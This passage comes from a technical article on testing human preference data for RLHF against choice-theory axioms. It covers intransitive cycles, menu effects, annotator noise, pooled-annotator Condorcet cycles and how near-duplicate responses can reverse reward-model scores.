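LFQA-HP-1M has the same limitation, even though it has more than four pairs per question across about 300,000 questions. Nearly all its prompts come from SHP-2, a collection of posts from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange in which preferences are inferred from votes. Comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A was posted later but has a higher vote score. If A is later and higher-scored than B, and B is later and higher-scored than C, then A is later and higher-scored than C, so these pairs can't form a cycle as long as each comment has one fixed score. The pairs also reflect the votes of many readers.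 Jahan and colleagues test transitivity only for language models acting as judges.

Another format asks for the best of several responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had annotators pick the best of four, since the annotator then has to read the prompt only once for four options. They fitted a reward model to these picks with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula:

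P(x from menu S) = e^r(x) / (sum of e^r(y) over every y in S).

Under the softmax choice formula, the probability of picking x divided by the probability of picking y is e^(r(x) − r(y)) on every menu that contains both. The formula therefore assumes that there are no menu effects, meaning that the other options never affect how x compares with y. One menu of four responses per prompt can't test this assumption, because the same annotator would also have to compare the same responses in pairs.

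Researchers can get many more comparisons from language models than from people. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had models compare ten responses to each question in pairs, which is enough to test Axiom τ. GPT-4o's comparisons contained a cycle for 64% of questions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A question counts toward this rate if even one of the 120 triples among its ten responses forms a cycle.

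The same paper comes close to testing Axiom ρ. Qwen2-72B selected the best of ten responses once from the full list and once through pairwise comparisons. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, selecting from the list scored 71.75% and pairwise comparison scored 74.73%, so the two methods must have selected different responses for at least about 3% of the questions. But average scores don't show whether one response clearly won the pairwise comparisons on those questions. If none did, a different selection need not be a menu effect.

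### A split for forced choice

Schenone's axioms are awkward for forced choice because a strict cycle breaks both of them. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), give a split that avoids this. They assume that a person picks exactly one option from every menu, and they define two conditions:

- **No Binary Cycles:** the person's pairwise choices never form a cycle.
- **Always Chosen:** if an option beats every other option on a menu in pairs, the person picks it from that menu.

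They prove that every violation of WARP breaks at least one of these conditions. Their proof uses induction on the number of options, but there is a shorter one. Suppose both conditions hold. Start with any option on a menu and repeatedly move to one on the menu that beats it. Because there are no cycles and the menu is finite, this must stop at an option that nothing on the menu beats. There are no ties, so that option beats all the others, and by Always Chosen the person picks it. Pairwise choices without ties or cycles form an ordering, so the person always picks the highest-ranked option, and WARP holds.

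Breaking either condition also breaks WARP, as we have already seen for cycles. The other condition is broken when x beats every other option on a menu in pairwise choices, but the person picks y from the full menu. This breaks WARP because they chose y when x was available, but chose only x from the pair of x and y.

Without ties, No Binary Cycles is equivalent to Axiom τ. Always Chosen is weaker than Axiom ρ, because it does not constrain choices from a menu on which every option loses to another. The earlier check for menu effects excluded those menus for the same reason. Under forced choice, that check is a test of Always Chosen.

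Manzini and Mariotti illustrate the split with a commuter who takes route A when routes A, B and C are all open. Road closures sometimes leave only two routes, and there are eight possible combinations of choices from the three pairs. In two of them, A beats both other routes, and a single ordering of the routes explains every choice. In another two, the pairs form a cycle. In the remaining four, B or C beats both other routes, yet the commuter rejects it when all three are open. The two faults never occur together with three options, because in a cycle no option beats both others. With four options, an annotator can break both conditions if answers A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all of them, but the annotator rejects D from the full menu.

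The two faults can also point to different ways of choosing. Manzini and Mariotti study people who eliminate options by applying several criteria in a fixed order. Suppose an annotator first discards any answer that is noticeably less accurate than another on the menu, then picks the clearest of the rest. Answer C is noticeably more accurate than A, and B falls between them, with no noticeable difference from either. A is the clearest, followed by B and then C. In pairs, A beats B and B beats C on clarity, but C beats A on accuracy. Given all three, the annotator discards A because C is noticeably more accurate, then picks B because it is clearer than C. If the annotator judged only accuracy, A would tie with B and B with C. Using clarity to break those ties creates a strict cycle. The annotator would repeat this cycle every time, unlike the traveller who flipped coins.

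Someone who eliminates options by applying criteria in a fixed order never violates Always Chosen. If x beats every rival in pairs, then for each rival, the first criterion that separates the two favours x. On a larger menu, each rival is therefore eliminated before any criterion could eliminate x.

An answer that wins every pairwise comparison but isn't chosen from the full set needs another explanation. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005), an earlier version of the article, gives choosing the median as one example. An annotator might pick the longer of two answers but the middle one of three, so the longest answer wins both its pairs but loses when all three are offered. An annotator who picks the shorter of two answers and the middle one of three also violates Always Chosen, because the shortest answer wins both its pairs but loses among the three. A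 failure of Always Chosen therefore shows a menu effect but doesn't identify the rule that produced it.

### Reading the patterns

The table below covers one annotator who has chosen from every menu and would give the same answers again. A pairwise winner is an option that beats every other option on the menu when the two are compared alone.

| Pattern | Schenone's axiom broken | Manzini and Mariotti's condition broken | What it shows |
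|---|---|---|---|
| No ties; pairs form an ordering, and larger menus follow it | none | none | A score explains every choice |
| No ties; pairs form an ordering, but the annotator rejects a pairwise winner | ρ | Always Chosen | A menu effect; a score can fit the pairs but not the larger menus |
| No ties; strict cycle, but the annotator picks every pairwise winner | τ and ρ | No Binary Cycles | No score fits the pairs; no separate evidence of a menu effect |
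| No ties; strict cycle, and the annotator rejects a pairwise winner | τ and ρ | both | Both an intransitive ordering and a menu effect |
| x beats y, and z ties with both; the annotator picks exactly the unbeaten options from every menu | τ | does not apply | Differences too small to notice, or qualities that are hard to compare |
| x beats z, z beats y, and x ties with y; the annotator picks exactly the unbeaten options from every menu | τ | does not apply | A threshold on a single score cannot be the explanation |

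### A test and its cost

We can tell all these patterns apart only if an annotator chooses from larger menus as well as pairs. A set of n responses has 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of two or more, which is every subset except the empty set and the n single responses.

| Responses | Pairs | Larger menus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 6 | 15 | 42 | 57 |
| 10 | 45 | 968 | 1,013 |

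Four responses are a sensible number. With only three, a cycle can't occur together with a rejected pairwise winner, two extra options can't change a choice jointly, and we can't separate a threshold from qualities that are hard to compare. A test could work like this:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt.
2. Show one annotator all 11 menus in random order, mixed in with menus from other prompts.
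3. Ask the annotator to mark every response they would accept as the best. If they mark more than one, also ask which they would pick if they had to.

The last question records ties and forced choices together, so researchers could see how many strict cycles disappear once the annotator can report a tie.

This takes 11 judgments per prompt instead of one, and the annotator sees 28 responses, counting repeats, instead of two. For 200 prompts, that makes 2,200 judgments, which would have added less than 4% to the 60,000 human judgments Ziegler and colleagues used for their summarisation models. Showing all 11 menus in a row would save reading time, but the annotator might remember and repeat earlier answers, and so look more consistent than they are.

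With ten responses, collecting all 1,013 judgments is impractical. A smaller design collects all 45 pairs and a random sample of the larger menus. If the annotator breaks the pairwise ordering on a tenth of those menus, a sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one case and brings the total to 74 judgments. The sample could easily miss a rarer menu effect. The design needs every pair because skipping those that earlier answers seem to settle, such as A against C after A has beaten B and B has beaten C, would assume the transitivity researchers want to test.

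Even the full test collects only one answer per menu, so a single mistaken answer can look like a cycle or a menu effect. Asking every question twice would require 22 judgments per prompt for four responses.

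## When one annotator answers the same question differently

We can test axioms τ and ρ only if each menu has one fixed choice. When an annotator picks answer A over answer B on Monday and B over A on Thursday, we first have to decide whether to treat the choice from {A, B} as A, B or a tie.

Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) point out in *Inferential Choice Theory* that each choice reveals only one option, never the full set the person would have been happy with. Even a steady annotator therefore never shows us a whole choice correspondence. A developer with one click per pair has to treat it as the fixed answer, while one with many clicks per pair needs a rule for combining them into one answer, and that rule can introduce faults of its own.

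### How often noise alone produces a cycle

Take an annotator who truly ranks A above B and B above C, and who gets each comparison wrong independently with probability e. There are two ways to end up with a strict cycle on record:

- A over B, B over C, C over A. Only the last answer is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)²e.
- B over A, C over B, A over C. The first two answers are wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e).

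The total is e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e], which simplifies to e(1 − e). This is 9% at an error rate of 10%, 19% at 25%, and 25% at 50%, when the annotator is choosing at random.

More responses per prompt make this worse. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so a 10% error rate produces about 11 false cycles per prompt on average. A slip between neighbours in the true ranking creates no cycle by itself, but a slip on any of the other 36 pairs creates at least one unless other slips cancel it. Even an error rate of just under 3% would therefore produce false cycles in about 64% of prompts. Hu and colleagues found cycles in the same share of prompts for GPT-4o's comparisons on HumanEval. Those cycles may well be real, but we can't tell from the 64% figure alone.

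Noise also produces false menu effects, and does so more often than it produces false cycles. Suppose the same annotator, with a 10% error rate on pairs, also chooses once from all three answers, picking the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. About 18% of the time, one answer will win both its pairs but lose the three-way choice, which looks like a failure of Axiom ρ with no cycle among the pairs. The pairs form a cycle another 9% of the time, so an annotator with a perfectly consistent ranking passes this four-question test only 73% of the time.

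Noise can also hide a real cycle. If the annotator's true preferences are cyclic and the error rate is 10%, the three answers form a cycle only when all are right or all are wrong, which happens 73% of the time. If one triad in twenty is a real cycle and the rest are orderings, real cycles make up only about 30% of recorded cycles. Asking the three questions again and keeping only the triads that give the same cycle twice raises that share to about 81%, provided the errors in the second round are independent of those in the first.

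A constant error rate is a simplification, since people make more errors on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model with three answers scored 1, 0.5 and 0, an answer beats the one ranked just below it 62% of the time, and the top answer beats the bottom one 73% of the time. If the annotator judges each pair once, the three judgements form a cycle 21% of the time, even though the annotator has the kind of score that reward modelling assumes.

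### Turning repeated answers into fixed choices

The obvious way to use repeated answers is to take a majority vote. With a 10% error rate, taking the majority of three answers per pair cuts the false-cycle rate from 9% to 2.7%, and taking the majority of five cuts it to under 1%. Voting barely helps on close pairs, where errors are more common. At a 40% error rate, the majority of five answers only cuts the false-cycle rate from 24% to 22%.

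A majority vote can't report a tie unless the votes split evenly, so an annotator who truly doesn't care will still seem to have a preference. Balakrishnan and colleagues study a family of rules that allow for ties, which they credit to a 1978 paper by the mathematician Peter Fishburn. Write P(x, S) for the probability that a person picks x from menu S. The rule keeps every option that the person picks at least λ times as often as the favourite:

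c(S) = all x in S such that P(x, S) ≥ λ × (the highest P(y, S) on the menu).

The researcher chooses a value of λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the rule keeps only the option the person picks most often, along with any that tie with it. At λ = 0, it keeps every option the person ever picks.

That last version works badly under the Bradley–Terry model, where every response has some chance of winning. With enough repeats, every pair becomes a tie, so both axioms hold and the annotator appears indifferent between all the responses. Fewer repeats are arguably worse, because slips turn some pairs into ties and leave others alone. With a 10% error rate and six answers per pair, an annotator with a strict ranking of three responses falsely fails Axiom τ 48% of the time, compared with 9% for a single answer per pair. The rate falls to 29% at 20 repeats and under 2% at 50, when nearly every pair is tied.

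Intermediate values of λ can make a true score look like a failure of transitivity. For example, responses x, y and z could have the earlier scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. With λ at one half, an option stays if the person picks it at least half as often as the favourite.

| Menu | Choice probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 62%, 38% | both |
| y, z | 62%, 38% | both |
| x, z | 73%, 27% | x |
| x, y, z | 51%, 31%, 19% | x and y |

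So x beats z, and y ties with both. Axiom τ fails because x beats z and z ties with y, so the axiom requires x to beat y, but x and y tie. Axiom ρ holds because x and y are the only unbeaten options on the full menu. Schenone's traveller example has the same pattern.

Writing the rule in terms of scores shows why. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loser's probability divided by the winner's is e^−(gap in scores), so at λ = ½ one response beats another only if the gap exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. This is a semiorder, the threshold relation Luce used for differences too small to notice. Here the threshold comes from the researcher's rule, so it would exist even if the annotator noticed every difference. For these three scores, Axiom τ fails for λ between about 0.37 and 0.61 and holds for all other values.

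An even more awkward case comes from Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, who use it to show that a person can pass at a low λ, fail at a higher one and then pass again. A person picks x over y with probability 4/5, y over z with probability 2/3, and z over x with probability 2/3. From all three, they pick x and z with probability 6/13 each, and y with probability 1/13. Applying Schenone's two axioms to these numbers gives every possible diagnosis:

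| λ | Pairs | Kept from all three | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/6 | all tied | x, y and z | holds | holds |
| above 1/6, up to 1/4 | all tied | x and z | holds | fails |
| above 1/4, up to 1/2 | x beats y; z ties with both | x and z | fails | holds |
| above 1/2 | strict cycle | x and z | fails | fails |

The person stays the same in every row. Ok and Tserenjigmid count the third row as rational because they allow two options to be incomparable and require only that wins be transitive.

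Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that Fishburn's rules are the only ones that meet four requirements, but every λ meets them equally well, so they give no basis for choosing one. One requirement is that if x and y have the same relative frequency in a pair and on a larger menu where y is the favourite, the rule must treat x the same way in both. Balakrishnan and colleagues advise a higher λ where mistakes are likely, for instance under time pressure. In their analysis of 26 people's choices between pairs of gambles, the inferred share of people satisfying WARP fell from 58% at λ = 0 to 31% at λ = 1.

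Asking a question fewer times also makes people look more indifferent. Frequencies in a small sample are unreliable, so Balakrishnan and colleagues drop an option only if a statistical test at the 5% level shows that its true probability is below the cut-off. At λ = 1, an option in a pair is kept if the person picks it at least once in 6 repeats, 6 times in 20, or 19 times in 50. Someone who picks B over A 30% of the time would typically pick B 6 times in 20, which counts as a tie, or 15 times in 50, which counts as a win for A.

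Ok and Tserenjigmid avoid choosing a single λ by using all of them. Their index is the share of λ values between 0 and 1 at which the person's choices pass, which is 5/12 for the person in the last table. Its drawback for checking annotators is that someone who picks at random from every menu gets a perfect score of 1, because random picking looks the same as being indifferent to everything. The swap index of Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester instead penalizes random picking. It finds the ordering that best fits the choices and counts how many better options the person passes over on average. For a choice between two options, a coin-flipper gets the worst possible score. Choice frequencies alone can't show which index is right for a given annotator, because a bored annotator and an indifferent one may produce the same clicks.

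### Conditions on the probabilities themselves

We can also skip the conversion and put conditions directly on p(x, y), the probability that a person picks x over y.

Stochastic transitivity is the closest relative of Axiom τ. It comes in several strengths, and all of them start from the assumption that p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least ½:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(x, z) to be at least ½.
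- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

If a person picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, the weak condition requires them to pick x over z at least 50% of the time, the moderate condition at least 60%, and the strong condition at least 70%. The weak condition is the same as Axiom τ at λ = 1, since at that setting x is at least as good as y when p(x, y) is at least ½. The strong condition holds for any model, such as Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of winning depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it.

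Perhaps the annotator has a strict ranking every time they answer, but not always the same one. Economists call this a random utility model. It implies a triangle inequality:

p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2.

A strict ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x", so under random utility their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. The same limit applies to "y above x", "z above y" and "x above z". For three options, the pairwise choice probabilities are consistent with random utility exactly when both inequalities hold.

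This condition neither implies weak stochastic transitivity nor follows from it. Someone who uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often will pick x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. These probabilities sum to exactly 2, so the triangle inequality holds, but the majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. The same arithmetic applies if the three rankings belong to three people. Conversely, someone who picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time, but x over z only 51% of the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, because 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.49 = 2.47.

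Ok and Tserenjigmid warn against treating random utility as proof of consistency. Their example is a politician who tosses a coin before every statement to decide whether to speak as a republican or a socialist. Each statement follows from a coherent set of preferences, but few people would call the politician consistent.

The Bradley–Terry model needs something stricter than any of these. According to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, comparisons fit the model if and only if the odds of x against y equal h(x)/h(y) for some positive function h. Multiply the odds around a triad and every h cancels, which leaves a product rule:

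p(x, y) × p(y, z) × p(z, x) = p(y, x) × p(z, y) × p(x, z).

If the answers are independent, the left side is the probability of recording a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability of recording it in the other. An annotator who fits the Bradley–Terry model is therefore equally likely to produce either. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, each direction has a probability of 10.4%. Recording one direction much more often than the other is evidence against the model.

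A failure of the product rule is not evidence of intransitive preferences, however. An annotator who has a strict ranking and a 10% error rate on every pair records one cycle 8.1% of the time and the reverse cycle 0.9% of the time. The rule fails because this annotator is no more reliable when comparing the top and bottom answers than when comparing neighbours, whereas under Bradley–Terry errors are less frequent when the gap is wider.

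Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, make this distinction precise by splitting comparisons into a score part and a cyclic part. They work with measured margins, but the same algebra applies to the logarithm of the odds, for which the product rule says that the three values around a triad add up to zero. Any surplus is the cyclic part. Take three options spaced one unit apart on the score, and add a cyclic part of size β to each step round the triad:

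- from x to y: 1 + β
- from y to z: 1 + β
- from x to z: 2 − β

The product rule fails whenever β is above zero. Strong transitivity holds up to β = ½, and weak transitivity holds until β reaches 2, where the annotator chooses x and z equally often. Above 2, the annotator's majority choices form a strict cycle. For the annotator with the flat error rate, the cyclic part is exactly half the size of the gap between neighbours, whatever the error rate, so this annotator is at the limit of strong transitivity. A reward model can therefore fit someone's choice probabilities badly and still rank every pair the way that person usually does.

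The conditions so far need only pairs, but the counterparts of Axiom ρ need at least one menu of three options. One counterpart is regularity, the condition that adding options to a menu never raises the probability of picking an option that was already there. Any mixture of rankings satisfies regularity, because an option that a ranking doesn't place first in a menu can't become first when options are added. The diner who switches to steak tartare when frog legs appear on the menu violates regularity.

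The other is Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the relative odds of choosing two options are the same on every menu that contains both. If a person picks x over y 25% of the time when those are the only options, then on a larger menu they must pick x a third as often as y, for example 20% against 60%. The softmax formula for choosing the best of several responses relies on this assumption.

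A footnote in Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper shows how easily independence can fail. Suppose a person picks x 20% of the time and y 80% of the time. If we add y′, a copy of y, the person splits the 80% between the copies, so the three probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%. The odds of x against y have changed from 1:4 to 1:2, although the person's preferences haven't changed and regularity still holds. But under Fishburn's rule with λ at one third, x now counts as chosen from the menu of three but not from the pair, which violates Axiom ρ. Responses sampled from the same language model can be near-copies of each other, so a researcher should remove duplicates before interpreting such a violation as a menu effect.

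| Condition | Menus needed | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | pairs | The person's usual choices don't form an ordering |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | pairs | No score works if the chance of winning depends only on the score gap and rises with it |
| Triangle inequality | pairs | No mixture of strict rankings explains the choices |
| Bradley–Terry product rule | pairs | No Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly |
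| Regularity | a menu of three and its pairs | An extra option made an old one more popular |
| Luce's independence | a menu of three and its pairs | An extra option changed the odds between two others |

### Testing one annotator for a true cycle

To judge whether a particular annotator's cycle is real, a cautious approach assumes weak stochastic transitivity and gives it up only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. For three responses, a simple test repeats each comparison and requires each of the three majorities in the cycle to be significant at the 5% level on its own. The test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the annotator's true probabilities don't form a cycle, at least one of the three majorities doesn't reflect a true preference, and that one will be significant at most 5% of the time.

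Suppose an annotator prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and answers accordingly 80% of the time on each pair. With 20 repeats per pair, a majority needs 15 votes to be significant. Each pair reaches that threshold with probability 80%, but all three do so only 52% of the time. With 23 repeats per pair, the threshold is 16 votes, which each pair reaches 93% of the time and all three reach 80% of the time. So 69 judgments across the three pairs give a reasonable chance of confirming one cycle among three responses to one prompt.

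That assumes a fairly decisive annotator. The test needs about 60 repeats per pair if the majorities are 70%, and roughly 240 if they are 60%. Fewer than five repeats are useless for this purpose, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row more than 5% of the time.

Developers usually want to know how common cycles are across a dataset, though, and rarely need to know whether one particular triad is cyclic. Asking about many triads twice is a much better use of the same budget for estimating how common cycles are. In the earlier calculation, a second round raised the share of real cycles from 30% to 81% with only six judgments per triad.

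Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed a more refined test in 1985, a likelihood-ratio test for large samples. It compares how well the data fit a model with unrestricted choice probabilities and one whose probabilities satisfy the inequalities of weak transitivity. Tests that impose such inequalities are called order-constrained. When the observed majorities in a triad form a cycle, the best transitive fit keeps the two stronger majorities as observed and moves the weakest to ½. The evidence for a cycle therefore depends on how strongly the data show that the weakest majority is above ½.

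An annotator who is indifferent between two answers chooses each with probability ½. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that a sequential test from 2021, built from binomial tests, has no guarantee in this case because its theory assumes that no pair is evenly split. The 2026 paper offers a likelihood-ratio test that covers this case and proves that, for any number of items, the worst-case false-alarm rate reduces to the three-item problem.

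Repeated forced choices can confirm a strict cycle, but even a perfect test of this kind can't confirm the intransitive ties that matter for Axiom τ. Suppose x beats y, while z ties with both. At λ = 1, a tie means a probability of exactly ½, and no finite number of repeats can establish that the probability is 0.5 instead of 0.501. The researcher would have to decide first how close to ½ counts as a tie or, more easily, give the annotator a tie button.

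*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that borrowing information from other pairs can reduce the need for repeats under strong stochastic transitivity, where estimates of the pair probabilities improve as the number of items grows. Moderate and weak transitivity are too loose to permit meaningful estimation. A researcher who wants to test the weak condition without assuming the strong one therefore has to collect the repeats.

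All these calculations assume that the answers are independent and that their probabilities stay the same. Annotators who remember a pair may repeat their last answer. Spacing out the repeats makes this less likely but gives annotators more time to change their minds. Someone who ranks the answers xyz in one session, yzx in the next and zxy in the third has no cycle within any session, but their combined answers form a cycle of two-thirds majorities. Researchers should therefore look for cycles within each session as well as in the total. They can also use the triangle inequality, which implies that the three majorities in a cycle can add up to at most 2 if the answers come from a mixture of rankings. Three majorities of 80% add up to 2.4, so no such mixture can produce them.

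Response times are an easier clue to collect. People tend to take longer to choose when two options seem about equally good, so a cycle with one much slower choice may come from a near-tie, while a cycle of three quick choices is harder to explain by indecision. The signal is weak for chatbot answers because annotators spend most of the time reading, and longer answers take longer to read. Comparing times on repeats of the same pair would remove the effect of length, although people also read faster the second time.

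Balakrishnan and colleagues extend their test to menus of three by checking whether a person picked an option too rarely compared with the favourite. They apply it to a participant in a 1972 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which people chose repeatedly among gambles. This participant picked x over z in 7 of 20 trials and split evenly between y and z. When offered all three, the participant picked x 2 times out of 30, y 13 times and z 15 times. With λ at 0.6, x and y each tie with z in the pairs, but only y and z remain on the full menu. This violates WARP because x tied with z in the pair, so it should have stayed in whenever z did.

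Which of Schenone's axioms fails depends on the pair of x and y, the one pair of the three that Tversky didn't report. Without it, the 70 recorded choices from one person aren't enough to tell. If y beats x, the survivors on the full menu are exactly the unbeaten options, and only Axiom τ fails. If x and y tie, the pairwise choices form a consistent ordering, and only Axiom ρ fails. If x beats y, both fail.

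## When the answers of several annotators are pooled

Tversky's participant made 70 choices about three gambles, but annotators of chatbot answers seldom make so many choices about so few options. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as one annotator per comparison, since a second would double the cost, and different annotators may judge different pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains on all the annotators' choices as if one person had made them. Even if every annotator is consistent, the pooled choices can violate either of Schenone's axioms.

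### A cycle that no annotator has

The classic example comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied voting. Three annotators rank three answers:

| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | y | z |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Cara | z | x | y |

Ana and Cara prefer x to y, Ana and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Cara prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a strict cycle, so the group violates Axiom τ even though each member satisfies it. Any strict cycle also violates Axiom ρ, so the failure of ρ here is not separate evidence of a menu effect.

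A developer with only one judgment per pair can't observe these majorities. Suppose a large pool divides equally among the three rankings, and a different randomly drawn annotator judges each pair. Each judgment agrees with the majority with probability 2/3, so the three judgments form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. If one annotator judged all three pairs, there would be no cycles.

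Pooled judgments can form a cycle even when the majority preferences don't. Suppose 60% of the pool ranks three answers xyz and 40% ranks them zyx. The majority on each pair then agrees with the ordering xyz. But if a different randomly drawn annotator judges each pair, the three judgments form a cycle 24% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. A cycle rate that looks like careless clicking can therefore come from two groups with firm and opposite views.

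Disagreement between annotators can't explain every cycle, though. The triangle inequality applies to a group of people with strict rankings just as it does to one person who switches between rankings, so the three majority shares in a cycle can add up to at most 2. Condorcet's example reaches that limit. If a group's cycle had three majorities of 75%, which add up to 2.25, and the sample was large enough to trust them, some annotators would have to be inconsistent themselves.

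### A menu effect that no annotator has

Suppose five annotators disagree about how long an answer should be. They see a medium answer x, a short answer y and a long answer z.

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | short (y) | medium (x) | long (z) |
| two | long (z) | medium (x) | short (y) |
| one | medium (x) | short (y) | long (z) |

The group prefers medium to short, medium to long, and short to long, each by three votes to two. These majorities form an ordering, so Axiom τ holds. But when each annotator picks the best of all three, short and long get two votes each and medium gets one. If the group chooses whatever gets the most votes, it chooses short and long. Axiom ρ then fails, because medium beats both of them in pairs. Long ties for first place even though it loses both of its pairs.

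In a single annotator, this pattern would show a menu effect. Here, nobody's opinion of any two answers changed when the third was added. Most of the group finds the medium answer acceptable, but only one person likes it best, and a vote for the best of three counts only favourites.

Disagreement about the ideal length alone can't produce a cycle like Condorcet's, which needs people who disagree about more than one quality. Everyone here has an ideal length, so nobody ranks medium last. Anyone who prefers long to medium therefore also prefers long to short, so if a majority prefers long to medium, a majority also prefers long to short. The same holds with short and long swapped. A cycle would require one of the two extremes to beat medium and lose to the other extreme, which these majorities rule out.

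Here too, pooling alone cannot violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an old one more popular. In the example, medium falls from 60% of the votes in each pair to 20% on the full menu, while short gets 40% both against medium and on the full menu. If short had risen to 50% when long was added, pooling alone could not explain it, because someone must have switched to short.

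### How near-duplicates reverse the scores

The softmax formula, which developers use when annotators pick the best of several responses, assumes that the odds between two responses are the same on every menu. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how pooled choices can break that assumption. Its simplest example has three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline", which means the same as "cat". Half the people like dogs and half like cats, so the messages get equal scores, and the formula gives each a third of the choices when all three are on the menu. But dog lovers would still pick "dog", so the true shares should be a half for "dog" and a quarter for each of the others.

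If the developer fits scores to such choices, the kind of response most people prefer can get the lower score. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and the menu has two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses split the 60% and get 30% each, while the other response gets 40%. To match these shares, the model has to score the less popular response higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29. With one response of each kind, it would score the popular response higher by about 0.41.

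Each person in this example satisfies both of Schenone's axioms, with a tie between the two responses they like. The pooled answers have the same fault as those of the five annotators above. The pooled choices from pairs form an ordering, but the pooled choice from the full menu contradicts it.

Xu and colleagues also work out when the reversal happens, assuming that people don't distinguish between responses of the kind they like and that the reward model has one score for each kind. With three or more responses per menu and enough data, the scores reverse if, counting only menus with both kinds, the popular kind has a larger share of the places than of the votes. In their simulation, the popular kind had 60% of the votes, and the language model that supplied the responses wrote that kind 80% of the time. On mixed menus of four, this fills about 66% of the places, so the scores reverse.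 A mixed pair has one response of each kind, so the popular kind fills half the places and gets the higher score. Perversely, the more often a language model already writes what most people like, the more likely its training is to push it the other way.

Xu and colleagues then tested this with a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, with an instruction to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an instruction to learn more about the question the other 70%. There were two training sets of 800 menus each:

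| Training menus | Share of choices that went to GPT-4 answers | Accuracy on 1,000 test pairs | Answers the reward model usually scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| one GPT-3.5, one GPT-4 | about 70% | about 70% | GPT-4 |
| one GPT-3.5, three GPT-4 | about 70% | below 50% | GPT-3.5 |

The reversal happens because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, less than the 30% that go to the lone GPT-3.5 answer. Since one model played all the annotators and there was only one question, the experiment doesn't show how often real menus split the votes this way. It does show that an ordinary reward model makes the mistake when the votes are split like this.

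Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairs as a possible fix, although they warn that this may have its own flaws. The obvious conversion, in which the chosen answer beats each of the others, would not have helped here. GPT-3.5 wins 30 of the 100 menus, and each win yields three pairs against GPT-4, for a total of 90. GPT-4 wins the other 70, but each win yields only one pair against GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore wins 90 of the 160 mixed pairs, and the fitted score gap exactly matches the softmax formula's. The developer has to show annotators actual pairs or remove the near-duplicates before building the menus.

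Some training methods can fail even with actual pairs. In inclusive learning, a response's score is the probability that the language model writes it. Suppose there are 10 possible responses of the popular kind and 100 of the other, and the vote is again 60 to 40. Each popular response should be 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one, but there are ten times as many unpopular ones, so the model writes the popular kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are many more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

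### What the fitted scores do with disagreement

Later work treats near-duplicates, which voting theorists call clones, as a problem for ordinary pairwise training too. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a response very similar to an existing one barely change any of the learned scores, and prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit doesn't meet this requirement.

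The reason is a result by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues. If the data cover every pair equally often, the standard fit, with a small penalty on large scores, ranks responses by their average win rate. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, an old voting rule. Condorcet's cycle shows how a clone can change it:

| Response | Average win rate | After adding a copy of z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 44% |
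| y | 50% | 56% |
| z | 50% | 50% |

Response y moves into first place because it usually beats z, and there are now two copies of z to beat. A copy like this matters when the pooled answers don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If one set of scores fitted every pair exactly, the same scores would still fit after z was copied, so the copy would make almost no difference.

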